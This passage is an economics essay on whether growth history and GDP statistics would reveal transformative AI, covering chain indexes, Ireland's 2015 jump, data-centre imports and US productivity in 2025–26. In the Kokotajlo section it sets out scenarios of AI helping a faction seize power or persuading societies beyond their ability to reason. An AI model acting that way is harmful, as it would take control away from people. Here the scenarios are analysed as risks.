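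Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether b equals 1, as Kremer found for population. He argued that the test should be whether b is above zero, since output reaches infinity at any positive value. He is right about the mathematics, but his reply doesn't help distinguish a rising curve from a single jump. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth in *A note on historical economic growth*. The figures don't seem to support a stronger claim.

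### Is a tenfold rise a precedent for another?

Davidson argued that since growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, another tenfold rise to 30% had some precedent. Jones objected that the ratio depends almost entirely on the ancient growth rate, which nobody knows. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite, and the same reasoning would make infinite growth plausible. The increase in percentage points depends much less on the ancient rate, and is about three points in each of these cases. Going from 3% to 30% would be a rise of 27 points, which has no precedent.

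Jones also pointed out that if income per person grew 30% a year, it would be roughly 1,000 times higher after 25 years. American income today is about 100 times the starvation threshold, so the gains over those 25 years would have to be ten times those of all human history. He thought this very unlikely, partly because people would have to replace most equipment and infrastructure every few years and partly because owners of the old equipment would resist. He added that computing has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up the economy.

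Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and put less weight on it afterwards, but he gave two replies. First, he imagined two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and might rise tenfold again. The other says that history shows only that growth can rise by 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% would be absurd, but the first economist turned out to be right. Second, he argued that the ancient rate should be one that lasted for several doublings, which rules out rates near zero.

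The story of the two economists shows that Jones's caution could have been wrong, but it was written with hindsight. An economist in AD 1 who predicted a tenfold rise would have waited about 1,800 years to see it. Forecasts made in ratios would have been wrong in most centuries, while those made in percentage points would have been badly wrong once.

### Why growth stopped rising

The strongest evidence against a continuing acceleration is that output per person in leading economies such as the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate since about 1870, although total output grew many times over. World output growth did rise until the 1960s, but mainly because poorer countries were catching up and population was growing faster. *Hyperbolic growth* notes that world output grew about 6% in 1965 and grows about 3.5% now, three doublings of output later. With b at 0.55, the growth rate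 should have tripled over those doublings.

Those who believe in the feedback loop answer that it broke. From about 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, a change known as the demographic transition. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, so each advance added fewer people who could have further ideas. If ideas also get harder to find, a steadily growing population produces roughly constant economic growth instead of a rising rate. For this reason, Davidson regards the levelling-off as confirmation of the theory.

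This explanation fits the timing for the world as a whole, since population growth and output growth both peaked in the 1960s, but it fits the United States less well. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in output per person stayed near its long-run average. He knows of no theory that explains constant growth as simply as the feedback loop explains acceleration, so he doesn't rule out that the steady period is a pause. If the estimates are right, there has been at least one long pause before, when growth fell by two-thirds in the first millennium AD and then recovered.

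The demographic explanation also undermines the forecast of 2047. If acceleration needs population to rise with output, and that link has broken, extending the old curve makes no sense. Davidson thinks AI could replace the missing population growth if it could do research as well as people can, because the added output from better ideas would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Whether AI will reach that level depends on how the technology develops, which can't be predicted from estimates of ancient populations.

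### What the record says about the odds

The base rate of accelerations depends on how one counts. Suppose there have been two since 10,000 BC, one with farming and one with industry. Two in 12,000 years implies a chance of about 1.7% per century. But output doubled about 15.5 times over that period, and if growth depends on the size of the economy, it makes more sense to count accelerations per doubling than per year. A century of 3% growth contains 4.3 doublings, which raises the chance of an acceleration in that century to about 42%. Roodman's model makes one almost certain. The same historical record therefore supports estimates from 2% to nearly 100%, depending on assumptions that can't be tested against it.

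None of these is the probability of 30% growth. World output has never grown by more than about 5% a year over any period in the long series, and the industrial acceleration took about two centuries to raise growth from 0.2% to 2%. The record is a good reason not to treat 3% as a permanent ceiling, but it gives little guidance on how much faster growth could get, or when.

It also suggests that an acceleration can be well under way before annual figures show it. Growth rose from 0.5% to 0.8% a year around 1820. If growth had then stayed at 0.8%, an economist would have needed about 170 years to confirm a rise that small, assuming today's statistics and year-to-year variation.

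## What would GDP statistics miss or distort if AI transformed production?

If AI made some goods almost free while others stayed scarce, official growth could jump and then fall back to normal, even if output of the cheap goods kept growing rapidly. Real GDP weights each good by its share of spending, and spending often moves away from whatever becomes abundant. GDP also leaves out free services and the work people do for themselves. It overstates growth less often, but those errors can be large. Ireland once reported 26% growth in a single year, mostly because companies had moved assets there on paper.

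### From spending to real output

Statisticians can't add apples to haircuts, so they start from money. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, describes the American procedure:

1. Record spending in each of a large number of detailed categories.
2. Build a price index for each category, set to 1 in a base year.
3. Divide spending by the price index to get a quantity. If spending on laptops is unchanged and their price index falls by 20%, the quantity has risen by 25%.
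4. Combine all the quantities into one total.

Until 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) valued every year's quantities at the prices of a single base year, so the measured growth rate depended heavily on that choice of year. Whelan calculated US growth in 1998 as 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Computing power was enormously expensive in 1970, so at 1970 prices the computers of 1998 dominate the total and push growth in a fairly ordinary boom year above the 30% threshold.

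A chain-type index avoids the problem by updating the prices every year. The BEA's version, named after the economist Irving Fisher, calculates growth between two neighbouring years as:

1 + growth = √[(Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀)]

p and q are the price and quantity of each good, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later years. The first ratio measures the change in quantities at the old prices, the second at the new prices, and the formula takes their geometric average. Multiplying the yearly results together gives growth over longer periods. To a close approximation, each good contributes its own growth rate times its share of spending. A good that takes 20% of spending and grows by 10% adds about two percentage points to total growth.

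### When one good becomes 100 times cheaper

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of software and 100 haircuts, each at $1. AI then cuts the price of software by 37% a year, so a unit costs one cent after ten years. People buy 26% more software each year, so after ten years they buy ten times as much. The number and price of haircuts stay the same.

| Year | Units of software | Price of software | Software's share of spending | Real growth, chained |
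|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1.00 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 126 | $0.63 | 44% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 316 | $0.10 | 24% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | $0.01 | 9% | 2.4% |

Software output keeps growing at the same rate, but total growth falls from 11.5% to 2.4% because software's weight in the total shrinks. An analyst who saw only the tenth year's figure would think the economy was growing at a normal rate.

The same quantities give very different growth with other weights.

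| Prices used | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 12.9% | 23.0% | 450% |
| Chained | 11.5% | 2.4% | 83% |
| Year 10 | 0.3% | 1.9% | 9% |

Someone who remembers paying a dollar for software might consider 450% a fair description of growth, while someone who grew up paying a cent would hardly notice the growth in software. The chained figure lies between the two, but it depends on what people spent over the period, so it isn't a neutral measure of quantities either.

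It also depends on how strongly they respond to lower prices. The fall in price is the same in every row below.

| Software bought after ten years | Software's share of spending by then | Chained growth in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 9% | 2.4% |
| 100 times as much | 50% | 26% |
| 1,000 times as much | 91% | 86% |

In the middle row, spending shares never change. Charles Jones used a milder case in a 2002 letter for the San Francisco Fed, in which computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output stays constant. If people always spend half their income on each, chained growth is a steady 5%, while growth at fixed prices gradually rises towards 10%. Whether a 100-fold fall in costs produces explosive growth therefore depends partly on demand, which benchmarks of AI ability don't measure.

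When output is chained, the parts no longer add up to the whole. In the first example, software output in year 10 is worth $1,000 at year-0 prices, but chained GDP in the same dollars is only $365. Whelan warns against subtracting real computer output from real GDP to find growth in the rest of the economy. For 1996–98, that method puts growth outside computers at 2.1% a year, compared with 3.8% for total GDP, and so greatly exaggerates the contribution of computers. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. The better method is to multiply the sector's growth by its average share of spending and subtract the result from total growth.

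### What the figures leave out

A chain index can't correct errors in the price indexes that go into it. In a 1997 article, the BEA acknowledged that its new method did not remove the bias in the detailed price indexes, which were used to deflate about three quarters of consumer spending.

Improvements in quality are the hardest part of output to measure. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* repeats an example from a recent paper. In 1922, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress, and by 1928 the same money bought an ornate one made entirely of silk. If the price index treats both as "a dress", it shows no change in price and the better quality doesn't count as more output. For computers, the BEA estimates what buyers pay for features such as speed, and counts more speed at the same price as a price cut. Doing this for a chatbot would require estimating what buyers pay for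 better answers.

When GDP statistics miss an improvement in a product's quality, the size of the error depends on the product's share of spending. Suppose chatbot subscriptions take 0.1% of spending, cost the same as last year and do twice as much. Ignoring the improvement lowers measured growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. If AI services took 5% of spending, ignoring the same improvement would lower measured growth by 3.8 points, which is more than the world economy grows in a normal year.

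Free services don't enter GDP as purchases, though the advertising that pays for some of them does. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated what generative AI is worth to its American users by asking how much they would want to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was about $98, which across some 82 million users came to roughly $97 billion for 2024, or 0.3% of US GDP. Answers to hypothetical questions are rough, but even if the true value were three times as high and had all arrived in one year, counting it in GDP would have added only about one percentage point to that year's growth. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that a perfect survey of this kind would solve the usual problem with measuring new goods, which often first appear at a price far below what some buyers would have paid.

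AI could also move work out of the market. When someone stops paying an accountant $300 and does the same tax return with a chatbot they already have, the return still gets done, but GDP falls by the accountant's fee. Statisticians treat cooking the same way, counting it in a restaurant but not at home. If 5% of market output moved into homes like this over ten years, growth would be about half a percentage point lower each year. The loss would be temporary if the accountants found other paid work.

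According to *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), $100 million spent on a factory counts as investment, but much of the same sum spent on building an AI model, redesigning the business around it and retraining staff counts as a running cost. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or dip while firms prepare to use a new technology, then rise once the preparation increases output, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

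Most forecasts also leave out these gains. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of AI's effect on growth, and 13 of them don't discuss consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. A GDP forecast can reasonably leave this out, but then it isn't a forecast of how much better off people will be.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, tried to measure living standards without GDP. They start from the value of a statistical life, which is calculated from the pay people require to accept small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of dying, the value is $10 million. People who have more to live for want more money for the same risk, so a rise in this value can reveal gains from new goods that price indexes missed. But the value also rises as people get richer, because an extra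 dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two effects.

For the United States, they find that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling on the usual calculation. Over 85 years, that is about 1.9% a year instead of 0.8%. But the result is sensitive to the interest rate they used. A rate four points higher would turn the fivefold rise into a fall of more than half, because an error of even one point a year compounds to a factor of about 2.3 over that period. The estimate supports the view that GDP misses a lot, but it is too uncertain to show how much.

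### Trammell's deeper objection

Better surveys and quality adjustments could in principle repair most of these gaps, but Trammell argues that one problem would remain however good the measurement. Real GDP consistently measures how well off people are only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions as they get richer (economists call such preferences homothetic). In fact, the share of spending that goes to food falls from nearly everything for a starving person to almost nothing for a billionaire. As a result, real GDP growth depends on the order in which changes happen.

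His example is an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have plenty of food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Real growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music too. A government could keep growth at 5% by banning quartets at the start. If the quartets instead disappeared later, GDP would fall and end up lower than in an economy that had never had them, even though both economies would produce the same amount of food.

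In a podcast interview with Epoch AI, a research institute, Trammell said that real GDP "is not a quantity". Two countries' economies could be identical to each other in 1950 and again in 2025, and chained GDP could still show different growth if the countries got the microwave and the iPhone in different orders. His interviewer, Anson Ho, replied that physicists call work a quantity even though it also depends on the path taken. That seems right about the terminology, but it doesn't make GDP a better measure for comparing possible futures.

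Trammell also constructs an extreme case in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet GDP growth never changes. By the time a good becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer ones. Books are a real example. Anyone can open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but readers spend their money on new books, which remain scarce.

Trammell accepts that people in countries with higher GDP live better, and that a country's richer decades are usually its better ones. But these comparisons don't show whether the faster-growing of two possible futures would be better. Countries compared in the same year have roughly the same goods available, and a country compared with its own past has usually gained both quantity and variety.

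How much this matters for AI depends on whether new goods would grow more slowly than old ones. Trammell says they might, since researchers would have to spread their effort over more products, but he concedes that some recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than old goods. Machines that sped up all work would also speed up the creation of new goods. Trammell sees about a one-half chance that growth will peak at ten times today's rate or more, so he treats the problem as a serious reason to doubt the link between AI and GDP, not as a forecast of slow growth.

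Going back to fixed prices wouldn't help. Trammell notes that if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would rise enormously, but the world wouldn't be rich.

### Growth that exists only on paper

Ireland's Central Statistics Office first reported that the economy grew 7.8% in 2015. In July 2016 it raised the figure to 26.3%, and later revisions have left it at about 25%. Employment grew only about 3%. Multinationals had moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries, and goods that foreign factories made under contract for those subsidiaries then counted as Irish output. Aircraft-leasing firms added to the jump.

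Ireland's statisticians followed the international rules, but the resulting GDP figure was useless as a guide to Irish incomes. Since 2017 the country's statistics office has also published modified gross national income, which removes most of the distortion. For 2016 it was about 30% lower than GDP.

A peak rule would not have excluded this jump, since output reached a record level and stayed there. A five-year average would only have diluted it, because one year of 26.3% growth followed by four of 3% still averages 7.3% a year. The jump added less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth, and perfect accounts would have cancelled even that by lowering GDP in the countries the assets had left. The trained parameters of an AI model are as easy to move as a patent. If a leading developer assigned its models to a subsidiary in a small country, that country could report explosive growth without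 any new data centres.

Revised purchasing-power rates can change the measured size of whole economies too. In December 2007 a new round of the International Comparison Program cut estimates of China's and India's output by about 40%. China's share of world output fell from almost 16% to about 11%, and the IMF lowered its figures for recent world growth by around half a percentage point, although no country's own growth rate had changed.

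Today, cutting the estimated size of every emerging economy by 40% would likewise reduce their share of world output from about 60% to about 47%, and world growth in 2025 from 3.4% to 3.1%. An upward revision could look like a small acceleration to someone comparing old figures with new ones, but no plausible revision of this kind could produce growth of 10%, let alone 30%.

### The 2025 accounting standard

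Countries calculate GDP using a common set of rules, the System of National Accounts. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version in March 2025, and most countries plan to adopt it around 2029 or 2030. It makes two changes that bear directly on AI. It treats data as an asset, so the cost of collecting and organising data for long-term use counts as investment and adds to GDP. It also lists AI separately within software, which the old rules already counted as investment.

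The new line will make AI investment easier to see. Counting data as investment will mainly raise the level of GDP, with a smaller effect on growth. If investment in data rose from 1% to 3% of GDP over ten years, including it would add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Figures for earlier years will be comparable only if they are recalculated, as with the American change of method in 1999.

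Firms rarely sell the data they collect, so statisticians will value most of it at what it cost to produce. If AI let a firm build the same dataset for a hundredth of the cost, the firm would appear to invest a hundredth as much, unless a price index reflected the fall in cost. The standard also still counts staff training and reorganisation as running costs, not investment, so much of the J-curve problem remains. It also excludes free digital services and unpaid work at home from GDP.

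### Decisive events before growth

Kokotajlo objects to growth thresholds because people could lose the ability to reduce AI risk, which he calls the point of no return, before output accelerates. This objection would hold even if statisticians measured output perfectly. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. He sees no reason to expect them to coincide.

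In some of his scenarios, AI is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but one system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to guide a political faction to power. In others, taking power is faster than accelerating the world economy, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Cortés, for comparison, conquered Mexico in two years. Rival powers might also keep their best systems for military use and sell none of the output. Or AI might become so persuasive that societies could no longer reason well enough to deal with it.

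He also describes a future in which each new technology takes years to spread. By the time the first robots and self-driving cars have raised growth, research has advanced so far that world growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%, so growth figures would give no useful warning.

In the most detailed objection to his comparison with European expansion, one commenter argued that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700. If the world's population had grown at even the lower rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied more than 4,000 times, but it actually grew perhaps 50-fold. On this view, anyone watching the right country would have had centuries of warning.

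Kokotajlo at first replied that world output had grown just as fast in several earlier periods, so an observer could have attributed the rise to recovery and noise. The commenter pointed out that those periods were short bursts, not comparable to growth over five centuries, disasters included. Kokotajlo then accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, but thought most of his points applied to both.

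Paul Christiano raised a different objection in conversation with Kokotajlo. AI products might take so little time to develop that firms could deploy each generation, and growth would rise, before a much more powerful generation existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. They disagree about how quickly businesses adopt AI compared with how quickly AI improves, and neither has evidence that would settle it. Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return could come before growth rises, and he allows that it could also come years after, but this is enough to show that normal growth does not prove safety.

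A flat GDP series would therefore not show that AI had changed little. Firms might be slow to adopt powerful systems, or the output might be free, too cheap to add much to GDP, or controlled by a few governments. If the price indices were sound, a flat series would show only that the things people spent most of their money on had not become much more plentiful. Fast growth would be better evidence that AI had transformed production than slow growth would be that it had not, because most of the omissions described above lower measured growth. An analyst who saw 30% growth would still have to check whether relocated assets or outdated prices had inflated the figure.

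### Other things to measure

Energy use is the most commonly suggested alternative to GDP, and at least one public bet on fast growth includes it. It has a physical unit and needs no price index. Trammell recommends it specifically for tracking how fast civilisation uses up the resources available to it. But it can be a badly misleading measure of output. The United States used no more energy in 2023 than in 2000, although its real GDP had grown by about 60%. More efficient chips could likewise let AI do far more work on the same power. Energy use can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did when China industrialised.

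Energy use would also be slow to show AI's effects. Sytsma cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity demand will more than double by 2030, to as much as Japan uses today. But data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so this would add roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in world electricity use. That growth rate varies by more than this from year to year.

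Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter's suggestion that the share prices of AI companies would be a much better signal than world GDP, since investors try to look ahead. But share prices reflect expected profits, not output. AI firms' shares could do badly during an acceleration if competition forced the firms to pass nearly all the benefits to their customers, and a bubble could raise share prices even if output wasn't accelerating.

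In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of an approaching singularity in several macroeconomic series. The most robust, in Trammell's view, is the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. If machines could do everything people do and kept multiplying, that share would have to rise towards 100%. Nordhaus found no such trend, and Trammell told Epoch AI that the series were just as flat when he updated them. He also warned that the test can lag badly. Accounting can also distort the capital share, as it did in Ireland in 2015, when the share jumped because companies moved profits there but not wages.

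Trammell's refinement is to calculate the capital share for a single product along its whole supply chain. Suppose a café charges $5 for a coffee, of which $1 goes to staff, $1 to the owners and $3 to suppliers of beans, cups and electricity. The $3 looks like a cost of materials, but each supplier in turn pays workers, owners and other suppliers. Following every dollar back gives:

kⱼ = cⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼkᵢ

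where kⱼ is the full capital share of product j, cⱼ is the share its own producer pays to capital, and aᵢⱼ is the amount of product i bought per dollar of product j. National input–output tables supply the numbers, and solving the equations for all industries together gives each k.

A value of 1 would mean that a product needed no human labour at any stage, so production could continue without people. If semiconductors reached that point, automation elsewhere might follow quickly, so this measure would give an earlier warning than the economy-wide share. Trammell found that the value for American semiconductors has stayed at about one half. But the detailed tables appear only every five years, so a fast change could be over before the next ones were published.

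## Do the figures to 2026 show an effect of AI?

World output has not accelerated, but spending on data centres and chips shows up clearly in the figures for 2025 and 2026. It has pushed growth in Taiwan above 10% and helped the world economy through the energy shock caused by the war in the Middle East. Gains from using AI are much harder to find. Output per hour in the United States has grown faster since the pandemic than before it, but the faster growth began before generative AI was widely used, and most attempts to tie it to AI have found a weak link or none.

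### Building AI and using it

A data centre adds to output only while firms are building it, and spending on data centres adds to growth only when it rises from one year to the next. If a country spends $100 billion on data centres one year and $150 billion in each of the next two, the extra $50 billion raises growth in the second year and adds nothing in the third. Productivity gains from using AI could last longer and lift trend growth, because output per hour would keep rising faster as the systems improved and more firms adopted them.

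Spending forecasts suggest how quickly the effect of building on growth could fade. Morgan Stanley estimates that capital spending by cloud-computing companies will be $946 billion in 2026, $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). The increase in 2027 is $714 billion, or about 0.6% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. In 2028 the increase is $110 billion, or 0.1%, so spending would add almost nothing to growth that year despite reaching a record. Even the 0.6% is probably too high, since it includes land purchases and higher equipment prices, neither of which is real output.

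### Why an imported chip adds nothing to GDP

National accounts divide GDP according to who buys the output:

Y = C + I + G + X − M

Y is GDP, C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Consumption, investment and government purchases include foreign goods, so statisticians subtract imports to count only what the country produced. An imported chip raises I and M by the same amount and leaves Y unchanged.

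Suppose an American firm spends $100 million on a data centre. It pays $50 million to American builders and suppliers and $50 million for servers from Taiwan that contain $10 million of South Korean memory chips.

| $ million | Investment | Exports | Imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| South Korea | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| World | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

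The American accounts show $100 million of investment but only $50 million of extra GDP. In world GDP, exports and imports cancel, so the whole $100 million counts.

An import share of one half is realistic. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, estimate that about half of American data-centre spending goes to imports, according to 金融界. They expect this investment to exceed $880 billion a year, or more than 2% of GDP, by the end of 2027, based on projects announced by May 2026. If it had risen by one percentage point of GDP over two years, with half going to imports, it would have added only about a quarter of a point to annual growth. Shortages may also slow construction. Delivery times for some gas turbines have risen from two years to more than five.

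Estimates that do not subtract imports are much higher. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that data centres and related investment made up about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, a reprint from The Economist, notes that such calculations do not deduct imported equipment. If half of the increase in spending went on imports, the 90% would fall to about 45%. Hindustan Times' *America's Tariffs Jolted the Global Economy* gives a share of "as much as half" for the same six months. Shares of growth are a poor guide to the size of the contribution, because they also depend on how much the rest of the economy grew. A contribution of 0.9 percentage points is 90% of growth when the economy grows by 1%, and 30% when it grows by 3%.

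Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, another paper by Federal Reserve staff, try to make the subtraction from public data. They add up the contributions to growth from software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then include net exports of computers and parts. Some imported computers are laptops for households, so they scale the trade figures down by the share of capital goods:

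w = capital goods / (capital goods + consumer goods)

If capital-goods imports were $90 billion in a quarter and consumer-goods imports $60 billion, w would be 0.6, and only 60% of the trade effect would count.

By this method, AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but the contribution net of imports varied widely. In quarters when imports surged, they offset much of the investment's contribution. The estimate is rough because the national accounts have no line for AI. The software and power categories include much spending unrelated to AI, and the calculation omits networking equipment that data centres need.

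Even a perfect subtraction would not show what growth would have been without AI, because data centres compete with other projects for money, workers and equipment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that surging investment in data centres pushes interest rates up, and that lower housing investment has offset this pressure so far. If some houses went unbuilt because data centres had made borrowing or building more expensive, AI's true contribution to growth is smaller than the amount recorded in the accounts.

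Price rises also make the boom look bigger than it is in real terms. Consumer prices for a category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years, according to 金融界's summary of the Fed paper. The IMF also finds, in its October 2026 outlook, that net trade in AI hardware has risen "exponentially" as a share of world GDP because of higher prices, not larger volumes, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026).

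### Growth that moves between countries

The IMF, as quoted by the Associated Press, sees 2026 as a year in which "growth is being reallocated across countries" according to how exposed each country is to the war and to demand for AI. It does not see the world economy as simply slowing or accelerating. The October projections below come from the Associated Press article and from IANS.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
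|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 8.8% | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| Advanced economies | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| World | 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

The countries that sell AI hardware gain most. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of net trade in it, and South Korea's growth rises from 1.1% in 2025 to 3.3% in 2026, despite the war. The United States and China are the main buyers, with more than three-quarters of net imports. According to The Straits Times, the IMF expects the US economy to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, as the large share of AI investment spent on imports offsets its boost to growth. Countries that import energy and sell nothing to the AI industry do worst.

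"Reallocated" slightly understates the loss, since world growth still falls by 0.4 points. AI also can't fully explain why the fall is so small. Petya Koeva Brooks, deputy head of research at the IMF, told Reuters that growth in 2026 would have been 2.5% if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut their use of oil. By that estimate, these adaptations added 0.6 points to growth, which makes it hard to say how much of the oil shock was left for AI to offset.

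The IMF also counts how many countries produce most of the world's growth. In October, 32 countries accounted for 95% of it, compared with 54 in April. AI could lower this number by concentrating growth in a few places, but the war also lowers it, because fewer countries are needed to reach 95% when dozens of economies stall or shrink.

### Double-digit growth in Taiwan

Taiwan's projected growth of 10.7% in 2026 would pass a 10% threshold on almost any definition. It is not a rebound, because output grew 8.8% in 2025. Taiwan last grew by more than 10% in 2010, when part of the rise was recovery from the financial crisis. Growth over 2025 and 2026 would make its economy about 20% larger than in 2024.

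Taiwan's growth comes from selling AI hardware, not from using AI to produce other things more efficiently. Exports count towards GDP, so a server sold to the United States raises Taiwan's GDP even though it adds nothing to American GDP. The rest of the economy has not kept up. The Hindustan Times article reports that consumer demand was low and other industries were struggling at the end of 2025, although one forecaster expected investment in plant and equipment to rise by 30% that year. As in Guyana, one product has transformed the national figures.

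Growth could drop to the projected 4.3% in 2027 even if hardware sales do not fall, because it slows as soon as exports rise less quickly. Sustained double-digit growth would need either ever larger increases in hardware sales or gains elsewhere in the economy.

Quality adjustment may partly explain why Taiwan has recorded real growth even though the IMF finds that prices, not volumes, have driven the rise in hardware trade. If a new chip costs twice as much as the old one and does three times the work, statisticians who adjust for quality record real growth, while those who don't record only inflation. Countries can therefore report different real growth from the same trade.

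None of this shows much in the world total. Taiwan produces about 1% of world output at purchasing-power weights, so its growth adds roughly 0.1 percentage points to world growth.

### American productivity since the pandemic

The search for gains from using AI has centred on the United States. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures, published on 5 November, in which output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The same release revised annual growth up to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* in the Polish business daily Parkiet. Growth was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

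Productivity growth slowed after 2024 while AI use spread. Two years of data are only weak evidence against an effect of AI, but they do not look like the start of a self-reinforcing rise.

Single quarters are nearly useless for judging the trend, as the initial estimates show. The first comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the next two from later editions of that release, and the last from The Tribune.

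| Quarter | Published in 2026 | Annualised growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 8 January | 4.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 5 March | 2.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6 August | 1.4%, later 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 5 November | 3.6% |

Someone who followed only these headlines could have announced a boom in January, its end in August and its return in November.

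The public argument began in February 2026, when Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has bet on faster productivity growth, estimated in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its average rate over the previous decade. Revised payroll figures had just shown that employers hired far fewer people in 2025 than first reported, so the year's output had taken fewer hours of work than previously thought. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity.

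The Economist's article used GDP and hours worked to estimate productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%. The official figure is now 2.3%, halfway between the two estimates. According to the article, the economy grew by 2.2% and employment by 0.1% in 2025, but output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly one year out of three since 1950.

Economists drew different conclusions from the same data. Imas (2026) first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in individual workplaces were not yet visible in national statistics. In March, after a large upward revision, he changed his mind and saw signs of AI in those statistics. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in February that most studies of the whole economy "find limited evidence of a significant AI effect", according to CNA's *Fed must dig deep on AI impact to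 make right rate calls*.

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a paper for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, Syverson (2026) puts productivity growth at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. If the difference lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher. That gain would be substantial but not unusual, since the 1990s boom raised productivity growth by about twice as much.

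A rise of 0.7 points would also take 36 years to confirm, according to the waiting-time formula with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Four years of data could reliably reveal only a rise of at least about 2.1 points. Even if AI had caused the whole pickup, and all of it had gone into faster GDP growth, it would have added only about 0.1 points to world growth at purchasing-power weights and 0.2 at market exchange rates.

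US productivity growth has risen, but GDP growth has not. According to the analysis by CSIS, a think tank, output has grown at about the same rate as in 2013–19, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. Output per hour has risen faster because hours have risen more slowly. In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output growth itself rose from about 3% to about 5% a year. For anyone tracking output, this difference from the 1990s matters more than the dispute over what caused the productivity gains.

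### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson explains the delay in gains with the productivity J-curve, an idea he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Measured productivity dips before it rises because the national accounts treat retraining and reorganisation as running costs.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and sells $10 million of services a year. In the second year, five of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI. Sales fall to $9.5 million, so measured output per worker falls by 5%. The better-organised firm that the five have produced is valuable, but the accounts show no output for it. In the third year all 100 serve customers again, and the new methods raise sales to $10.8 million. Measured output per worker rises by 13.7% that year, although the gain since the first year is only 8%.

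Measured total factor productivity is also wrong in the third year. It counts the whole 8% as better technology, although part of it is a return on the redesign work, which the accounts never recorded as an input. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later. Syverson writes that for earlier technologies, the period when it is too low could last well beyond a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10%.

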